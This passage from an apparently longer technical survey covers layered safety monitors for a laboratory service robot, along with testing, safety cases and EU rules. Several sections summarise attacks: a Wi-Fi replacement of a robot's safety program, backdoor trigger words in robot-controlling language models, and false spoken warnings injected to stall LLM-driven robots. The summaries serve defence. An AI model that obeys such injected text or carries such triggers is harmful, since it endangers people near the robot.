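*Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) measured the delay that encryption and authentication add in medical devices that use DDS, the messaging standard underneath ROS 2. The effect was greatest for small messages, because part of the overhead is the same for every message. Speed commands are small, so the laboratory robot's builder should measure the monitor's reaction time with security switched on. Protecting messages in batches reduces the overhead, but a stop command should not wait for a batch to fill.

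Authentication establishes who sent a message, but the message can still be false. Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, compromised software on a robot arm's computer while ROS 2's security was on. In all 100 trials, the arm did something unauthorised while the operator's display showed normal work. Four statistical checks for false data caught at most 13% of the attempts. The researchers recommend that each sensor sign its own measurements. They assume that no independent, trusted sensor is observing the robot, but a separate monitor can provide one.

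*SoK* (2026), a survey of robots that run on foundation models, describes how attackers can also undermine security by tampering with security configuration files or encryption software.

### RIPS: looking for intruders

RIPS, the prototype that Soriano-Salvador and colleagues built, checks for signs that an attacker has already taken over one of the robot's programs. It subscribes to topics like any other ROS 2 program and applies rules about which programs are running, which ones publish and subscribe, and what the messages contain. When a rule detects a problem, RIPS raises the alert level, which can switch the robot into a restricted mode, for example with navigation disabled.

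In the RIPS attacker model, attackers may tamper with network traffic, take over programs and deceive sensors, but they cannot compromise RIPS itself. ROS 2's security must also be in strict mode, and messages must go to all subscribers at once so that a compromised program cannot leave RIPS out.

The team tested RIPS on a TIAGo, a wheeled service robot with an arm. In one experiment, a program that normally recorded video tried to send the robot into a forbidden part of the room. RIPS detected this because the program had subscribed to progress reports meant only for navigation software. Over ten runs, RIPS took an average of 0.83 seconds to respond. At top speed, the laboratory robot would travel 1.0 m in that time and need another 0.72 m to brake.

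Monitoring every topic was impractical because it slowed down the network and the other programs. When RIPS monitored one topic, it responded to a malicious message in 0.15 seconds on average. When it monitored all topics except the two heaviest camera streams, the median was 1.1 seconds. The reported average was 3.8 seconds, but this may be a misprint, because its standard deviation is impossibly large for ten runs. RIPS could therefore help against an intruder who needs several seconds to do harm, but it is too slow to protect somebody standing in front of the robot.

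Other researchers have since worked on detection and enforcement. *Securing Swarms* (2025) cites detectors of message floods on ROS 2. The best detector trained on labelled attacks was 97% accurate, and one trained without labels was 64% accurate. The lower figure may be a better guide to unfamiliar attacks, which have no labelled examples. RIPS also left checking ROS 2 actions to future work. Paltrinieri and Ferrando's monitor can reject an action before the robot moves, but they designed it for safety rules and did not test it against intruders.

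### The monitor's own settings

The MiR-100, an industrial transport robot, had most of what an independent monitor needs. Its safety-rated laser scanners sent signals to a separate controller, which cut the motor power if anything came too close. But the controller was connected to the robot's internal network, and both still had default passwords. *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) describes a demonstration that an attacker could replace the safety program over Wi-Fi. The robot still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them. An attacker could also use the same weakness to disable the emergency stop. The manufacturer has since fixed it.

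Researchers have found similar weaknesses in newer robots:

| Robot | Disclosed | Who could get in | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree robots | 2025 | Somebody with the encryption key built into the robots | Abuse the Bluetooth setup |
| Unitree Go2, four-legged | February 2026 | Somebody able to send it internal messages | Run any program with full rights |
| Unitree G1, humanoid | August 2026 | Somebody within Bluetooth range | Take over the computer that runs its movement |
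| Ghost Robotics Vision 60, four-legged | 2026 | Anyone on its internal Wi-Fi | Steer it, change its sensors or trigger its emergency stop |

The first entry comes from *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), which also mentions earlier flaws in the Vision 60 that a Spanish agency disclosed in October 2025. The Go2 entry comes from Laflamme's *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (2026), and the last two from Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). Unitree has released an update that reportedly fixes the G1, while the Vision 60 had no reported fix in December 2026. Unitree's robots appear often partly because they are affordable and easy to study. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) argues that other manufacturers' robots share the underlying problems.

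An attacker with full control of the main computer also controls every monitor that runs on it, which may include the in-channel and plan monitors. An independent monitor is protected only if the attacker cannot also reach its board.

The argument for a stopping path with no network connection is that most known weaknesses in robots can be exploited remotely. Modern Robotics reports on a new database of weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software. Of its 1,134 assessed records, 897 (79%) describe attacks over a network or from nearby, and only 8 require somebody to touch the hardware. Only half of the 255 robot-specific records have a confirmed fix. These figures count known weaknesses rather than attacks, and researchers may look harder for remote ones. Still, a wire from the laboratory robot's monitor to its relay, with no radio on the board, would rule out most of these routes.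 Technicians could change the settings through a cable, with the drive power off.

### Signed updates

A signature check would probably have blocked the altered program on the MiR-100, even with the default passwords in place. The builder signs each new version with a secret key, and the monitor's board rejects any program without a valid signature. The board should also reject older versions, which may have valid signatures but known faults.

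A signed program can still be faulty or malicious, because the signature only confirms where it came from. If the builder signs such a program and installs it on every monitor on the same day, all of them can fail together. The independent monitor should therefore get its updates at a different time from the other monitors, after the new version has run elsewhere.

Many robots also contain software that their builders did not write. Shen and colleagues counted about 4,400 ready-made ROS software packages from outside the main verified publishers, downloaded 7.6 million times in total. These packages give an attacker many places to hide malicious code, though the count doesn't show that any of them contain it.

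A language model can also have a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears. *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026) describes researchers' work on such triggers and on PROTEA, their system that looks for unsafe plans before the robot carries them out. A plan monitor can help because it checks the plan, whatever caused it. But if the planner and the monitor use the same model, both may contain the backdoor.

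### Attackers who want the robot to stop

Most of these defences stop the robot when something seems wrong, so an attacker may try to trigger them to disrupt the work, leave the robot blocking an exit, or annoy the staff until somebody switches the monitor off. Even without an attacker, false alarms led Uber to suppress its cars' emergency braking for a second.

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, attacked a robot in a simulated home by adding short false warnings to the transcript of its microphone audio. The five most effective phrases stopped the robot in an average of 68% of trials across four models. Two different warnings worked better than the same one repeated, apparently because the models treated them as independent evidence, even though both came through the same microphone.

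Telling the models to distrust everything they heard reduced the stops to 12%, but then all four responded to fewer than 7% of real hazards. One of them, Qwen3-VL, was still disrupted in 98% of trials, mostly because it kept acknowledging the warnings instead of working. Steinberg and Gal recommend hardware interlocks and checks outside the language model, but they tested only changes to the models' instructions.

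Images can also make vision-language-action models stop acting and ignore later instructions. The attack in *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this in an average of 76.2% of attempts. If this happens while the laboratory robot is inside the closed cold store, the robot needs a backup controller that can drive it out without the model.

The same abuse is possible under the stricter rule for sharing data, which lets a monitor use the main controller's information only to become more cautious. An attacker who alters the map cannot make the monitor less cautious, but could mark every door as closed.

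The laboratory robot can obey every shouted "stop", because stopping in an empty corridor does little harm. It can then check the reason before it restarts, for example by reading a thermometer on the motor to see whether the motor is overheating. The robot should also record which sensor or message caused each stop. If it keeps stopping in the same place, the staff can look for a hidden loudspeaker or a mirror before they assume the monitor is faulty.

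## Testing the layers and judging whether they are enough

The laboratory robot's reaction time of 0.2 s and its braking rate of 1.0 m/s² are only assumptions until somebody measures them on the actual machine. The builder can test the monitors in five stages:

| Stage | On the laboratory robot | Mistakes it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Prove the monitor's logic | Verify that the rules keep the robot out of every catastrophic state in the model | Gaps and contradictions in the rules |
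| Inject faults into the main controller | Freeze the speed command at 1.2 m/s, or shift the map by one door | Faults that the monitors miss, or that disable them |
| Test each layer alone | Switch off the other monitors and roll a dummy towards the robot | A broken layer that the others were hiding |
| Test the layers together | Repeat the tests with every monitor on | Conflicting interventions and accumulated false alarms |
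| Run the monitors silently | Log what they would have done on real errands | False alarms, and situations that nobody thought to test |

Builders are most likely to skip the third stage, because testing the robot with all its monitors on seems more realistic. But if the in-channel monitor always slows the robot in time, the independent monitor never has to act, and the robot could pass a hundred tests with the relay that cuts its drive power stuck closed. Since the third stage removes protection, testers should use a dummy, an empty corridor and a separate emergency stop.

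### What a proof of the logic covers

*LeanSafeHRC* is a strong example of the first stage because its monitor runs on the same definitions that Lean 4 verifies. The monitor receives the distance to a person, the robot's speed, the contact force and any emergency signal. It uses these to assign one of four risk levels, each with its own action: continue, slow down, make a protective stop or make an emergency stop.

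*LeanSafeHRC* proves three main properties of its monitor. The monitor never chooses an action that its policy forbids at the current risk level. It lets the robot continue unrestricted only when the level is "safe". It always chooses the mildest action that the policy permits.

The proofs hold for any thresholds, so they would be equally valid with a stopping distance of 5 cm or 3.20 m. The monitor also evaluates each moment separately and has no input for the person's speed, so it responds the same way to somebody walking towards the robot as to somebody walking away. Its policy permits an emergency stop at every risk level, although stopping is the wrong response when the robot is pressing a person against a door frame.

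The proof does not cover sensors or message systems. Adnan Rashid, who developed the monitor, ran it on seven written descriptions of a situation but has not yet connected it to a robot. The later stages of testing have to cover everything between a real person in the corridor and the distance value the monitor receives.

### Injecting faults: the RAVEN surgical robot

Fault injection means deliberately corrupting a system's data or code to test whether its protections respond. Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems*, did this on RAVEN II, a research robot that a surgeon operates from a console. Its control software checks the motor commands and sends a regular signal to a separate safety controller. If the software detects an excessive current, it stops sending the signal, and the safety controller applies the brakes.

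The researchers used STPA to choose faults that could plausibly lead to harm, which gave them 45 scenarios. They then ran 2,146 injections while the robot repeated a recorded surgical movement. Most had no visible effect, or crashed the system before it had logged the result completely, so the large total is less informative than it sounds. The researchers repeated the scenarios with visible effects, in 368 injections, and recorded the results by hand. These are some of them:

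| Injected fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong motor positions | The software detected the fault and triggered an emergency stop |
| Motor speed estimate repeatedly set to zero during start-up | An instrument overshot and hit the surface below it |
| Constant false torque command | Both arms jumped and their cables broke |
| False messages about the safety controller's state during start-up | The robot kept repeating its start-up procedure |

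Alemzadeh and colleagues traced the undetected hazards to four gaps. Nothing monitored the start-up procedure or the USB link between the software and the hardware. No hardware checked the motor commands, and the safety controller received no feedback from the motors or brakes. RAVEN's original specification required this feedback, but the robot as built did not have it, so a review of the design documents alone would not have revealed the missing feedback.

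On the laboratory robot, the builder should therefore also inject faults after the in-channel monitor, just before the motors, where only the independent monitor can still catch them. The builder should inject some faults during start-up and just after a stop. Others should target the monitors themselves, for example by unplugging a scanner or making it repeat an old scan.

The injection tool can cause failures too. RAVEN's control loop has to finish its calculations within a millisecond. A tool that inserted faults while the software ran delayed the loop enough to make the instruments vibrate, so the researchers built the faults into the code beforehand. A tester can check for this problem by first running the tool without injecting a fault.

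### What to measure

The same five measures apply to every stage that involves the robot:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Hazards caught | Share of demands on which the monitor intervenes early enough to prevent harm |
| Hazards missed | Share of demands on which it intervenes too late or not at all |
| False alarms per hour | Interventions with no hazard present, divided by the hours of operation |
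| Time to a safe state | Time from when the sensors register the hazard until the robot reaches a safe state, including the longest time in any test |
| Task success lost | Success rate on harmless tasks without the monitor, minus the rate with it |

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, describe what happened when they left out the last measure. Their acceptance test counted only violations, so a robot that never moved would have passed. Their shield discarded a simulated robot arm's action if it broke a rule. It removed 98% to 100% of violations on five of six tasks, but the robot no longer completed any of the six. One rule forbade a zone across the middle of the workspace, so the shield discarded the whole action on 75% to 100% of steps.

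*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends also reporting how often the monitor intervenes and how often the robot recovers afterwards. *CoFreeVLA* (2026) tested a collision monitor on a two-armed robot. The monitor alone reduced collisions, but a blocked robot had no way to get back to a workable path. Adding a recovery procedure reduced collisions further and increased the number of tasks the robot completed.

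### Removing one layer at a time

A second layer can make a robot look safer simply by stopping it more often. *WAtcher* (2026) adjusts the monitors to avoid this, so that each arrangement rejects about the same share of actions. One layer is conventional software that checks a robot arm's joints and speeds, and whether its path hits anything. The other is a learned monitor called Safe-Guard. Of the same 400 trials, 60 remained hazardous with the conventional layer alone and 36 with both layers. Most of the improvement came from fewer objects losing their support.

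This is good evidence that the two kinds of monitor catch different hazards. The conventional layer even had an advantage, because it received the exact shape and position of every object. On a real robot, it would have to rely on cameras or scanners.

In *CT-SAFR*, Temel (2026) removed layers one at a time from a simulated warehouse robot directed by a language model. The first layer checks the logic of the model's written reasoning. The second checks physical limits, such as the distance to workers. The third makes the model reason five times and compares the resulting actions. The fourth explains the decision to a human operator.

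| Active layers | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|
| None | 18.3% |
| Logic only | 14.5% |
| Physical limits only | 9.3% |
| Repeated reasoning only | 11.2% |
| All except logic | 5.8% |
| All except physical limits | 9.2% |
| All except repeated reasoning | 12.7% |
| All except explanations | 2.4% |
| All four | 2.4% |

Removing any of the first three layers made the full system much less safe. Removing the explanations did not change the share of unsafe outputs, but having them cut operators' response time from 12.3 seconds to 4.7.

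With the physical limits alone, 9.3% of outputs were unsafe, but the figure was 12.7% with the logic check added and no repeated reasoning. This is hard to explain, because an extra check should not make the robot less safe. Perhaps the model had more chances to produce an unsafe output that passed, since it tries again when the logic check rejects its reasoning, but Temel does not discuss the discrepancy. Temel calculated the reported 4.6% false-alarm rate for the whole system by assuming that the layers' false alarms are independent. Replication by other researchers would be especially useful because Temel has applied for a patent on the architecture.

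A layer's performance by itself can differ from what it adds to the others, so a builder should test both. In LabGuard's pouring test, Yang and colleagues ran each part alone. The filter that limits the arm's position and speed achieved most of the complete system's reduction in violations by itself, leaving 0.9 per episode compared with 0.6 for the complete system. They did not remove the parts one by one, so the results don't show how well the rest would do without this filter.

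### Running silently in the building

In the last stage, the robot does real errands while the in-channel and plan monitors only record what they would have done. The independent monitor stays on, and a person carrying a stop button walks with the robot.

False alarms soon show up in the log. At the rates in the earlier example of the learned judge, a working week would bring about 65 false alarms but only about five unsafe plans, far too few to measure how often the judge misses one. The log also can't include hazards that no monitor detected, so somebody has to compare it with video recordings and staff reports.

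A silent monitor logs alarms but doesn't stop the robot. Its log is less useful after the first alarm on an errand, because the robot carries on into situations it would not have reached if the monitor had stopped it. Silent runs also don't use the brakes, so they can't replace the stopping tests.

### What 3,000 successful stops establish

Suppose the laboratory robot's independent monitor handles 3,000 demands without a failure. If its probability of failure on demand is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance is about 5% at *p* = 0.1% and lower for any larger *p*. The builder can therefore say with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is at most about 0.1%.

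In general, the upper bound after *n* demands without a failure is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Even a single failure raises the bound noticeably:

| Demands | Failures | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% |
| 3,000 | 2 | 0.21% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% |

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- **The demands are independent.** If testers repeat 30 situations 100 times each, and the repetitions always give the same result, they have really tested only 30 demands. The bound is then 9.5%.
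- **The tests resemble real use.** If 10% of real demands are hard, such as a person kneeling behind a trolley, a realistic set of 3,000 contains 300 of them. For the hard demands alone, the bound is 1%.
- **The robot stays the same.** New software or worn brakes can make the earlier results invalid.
- **Somebody notices and counts every failure.** Testers may not discard one because the situation seemed unusual.
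- **The testers choose the number of demands in advance.** They may not extend a test that went badly until the figures look acceptable.

At 20 demands a day and 250 working days a year, a failure probability of 0.1% per demand would mean about five failures a year. The 99% chance of ten years without a failure requires a probability of about 1 in 5 million. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take 15 million demands without a failure, or 3,000 years of normal work. The builder can't shorten the testing by multiplying the bounds for two monitors, because their failures may be dependent.

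Testing is still the best way to find out that a monitor is not good enough. To claim extreme reliability, the builder also needs a design simple enough to verify and evidence about each part.

### The safety case and its defeaters

A safety case sets out why somebody believes a system is safe enough, in a form that a reviewer can challenge. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) from the British consultancy Adelard wrote templates for the safety cases of autonomous systems that use machine learning. Their method divides a case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two.

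For the laboratory robot, one claim could be that it always stops before it touches a person walking towards it. The argument is the stopping-distance calculation, which depends on three smaller claims: the scanner detects anyone within 3.20 m, the brakes engage within 0.2 s, and the robot slows at 1.0 m/s². Test records support each one. A "side claim" states why these three are enough, here because nobody in the building approaches faster than 1.6 m/s.

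A defeater is a reason why the argument might fail. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a recording of the robot hitting the dummy. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as the fact that the testers tried the brakes only on a dry floor. The side claim also has a defeater, which is that people sometimes run. For a person running at 3 m/s, the required distance would be 5.16 m.

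The builder can respond with more evidence, a simpler design, a different argument or a narrower claim. A claim that covers only dry floors is easier to defend, but then something has to keep the robot off wet floors.

Bloomfield and colleagues collected defeaters for monitor architectures in workshops with British defence staff and outside experts. A reviewer can use them as a checklist:

| Published defeater | What to ask about the laboratory robot | Possible remedy |
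|---|---|---|
| The software differs from the intended design | Do the triggers in the code match the verified rules? | More verification |
| The monitor is sometimes too slow | What was its longest reaction time with all cameras running? | A simpler monitor |
| Too many or too few interventions cause harm elsewhere | Could a needless stop trap somebody? | An analysis of the whole system |
| The robot leaves its permitted conditions unnoticed | How would it detect a wet floor? | Limits on where it may drive |
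| Nobody can fully verify a learned monitor | Does any claim require the judge to be right every time? | A claim about its error rate instead |
| The monitor and the component it guards share weaknesses | Would the same glass door defeat both scanners? | A different kind of sensor and a separate computer |
| A faulty part sends conflicting data to different components | Could two monitors receive different positions from the same source? | A design based on an explicit list of such faults |
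| The tests leave out part of the permitted conditions | Did anyone test a person kneeling behind a trolley? | More tests |
| The simulated surroundings are unrealistic | Do simulated laser beams pass through glass? | An independent review of the simulator |
| The monitor becomes outdated | Who repeats the tests after a change of wheels or software? | A procedure for every change |

These are only examples, and Bloomfield and colleagues describe the systematic search for defeaters as an open research problem. Combining the remaining doubts into one level of confidence is another open problem. In practice, a reviewer has to judge whether those doubts are acceptable. The reviewer should also try to build a case against the claim, since the robot's designers may overlook its weaknesses.

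Changes are a particular problem for learned software, because nobody can tell what has changed by inspecting a new version. Qin and colleagues tested a gate that releases a new version of a robot skill only if it performs well enough in trial runs. The gate blocked all 12 versions they had deliberately made worse, but also rejected 22.5% of the sound ones. A second check, meant to detect a bad version after its release, caught only nine of the 12. The same training method reached peak success rates from 23.3% to 73.3% depending on its random starting point, so a single training run is a poor basis for comparing methods.

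### Which standards apply

No single standard covers a wheeled robot with an arm, a language model and three monitors:

| Document | Subject | Use for the laboratory robot |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Industrial robots | The arm, but not the mobile platform |
| ISO 13849 | Safety-related parts of machine control systems | The chain from the scanner to the brakes |
| IEC 61508 | Functional safety of electronic and programmable systems in general | The monitor's board and its software |
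| ASTM F3269 | Runtime assurance for aircraft | A model for switching to a backup controller |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | AI in functional safety | Guidance on whether a learned judge can have a safety function |

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control and protection systems working correctly. The functional safety standard ISO 13849 grades safety functions from a to e. At level d, a common target for industrial robots, a safety function has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. If the laboratory robot works eight hours a day, its 3,000 successful stops take 1,200 hours and support a claim of no more than one failure in 400 hours. Such a test is far too short to demonstrate level d, so the standard relies mainly on failure data for the parts, redundancy, fault detection and a controlled development process.

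ISO started a separate project, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must actively balance, such as humanoids. A builder who puts the laboratory robot's arm on legs therefore can't just cite the arm's standard.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It exempts machines specially built for research and for temporary use in laboratories, but a robot that fetches boxes every day probably doesn't qualify. A laboratory that builds such a robot for its own use counts as the manufacturer and has the same duties as a company that sells one.

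Manufacturers must first eliminate hazards where they can, then protect against the rest, and finally inform users of the remaining risks. A monitor belongs to the second step. None of the three monitors detects the film of solvent, so the builder should start with the first step, for example by keeping the robot out of rooms where people pour solvents.

The strictest approval procedure covers safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. According to the European Parliament's summary, a third party must assess them. The regulation does not define "self-evolving" in its list of terms. A monitor that keeps learning after installation would presumably count, but it is less clear whether a learned judge that stays fixed after training would. The builder should settle this with an assessment body before the safety case relies on such a judge. The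 laboratory robot's independent monitor does not learn, so it falls outside this category.

Several of the regulation's technical requirements affect how a builder designs and tests monitors:

- Neither the machine's own learning nor its operators may change safety settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard.
- A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.
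- Such a machine must also record data about the decisions of its safety software, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year.
- The record of safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload.
- Users must be able to test the safety functions where applicable, with any special equipment that this requires.

The laboratory robot could therefore come with a dummy and written instructions for a stopping test, which the staff could repeat after every repair.

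The rules for AI in machinery are still changing. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to remove machinery and its AI safety components from the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk rules, partly to avoid duplicate requirements. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation (Ståhl and Romani, 2026, *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*). The AI Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

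Ståhl and Romani, writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, object that the Machinery Regulation lacks equivalent AI-specific obligations in areas such as data governance, bias and cybersecurity. The objection is stronger for data governance than for cybersecurity, because a learned monitor may miss people who rarely appear in its training data, while the regulation already requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Until new standards exist, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani point out that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee.
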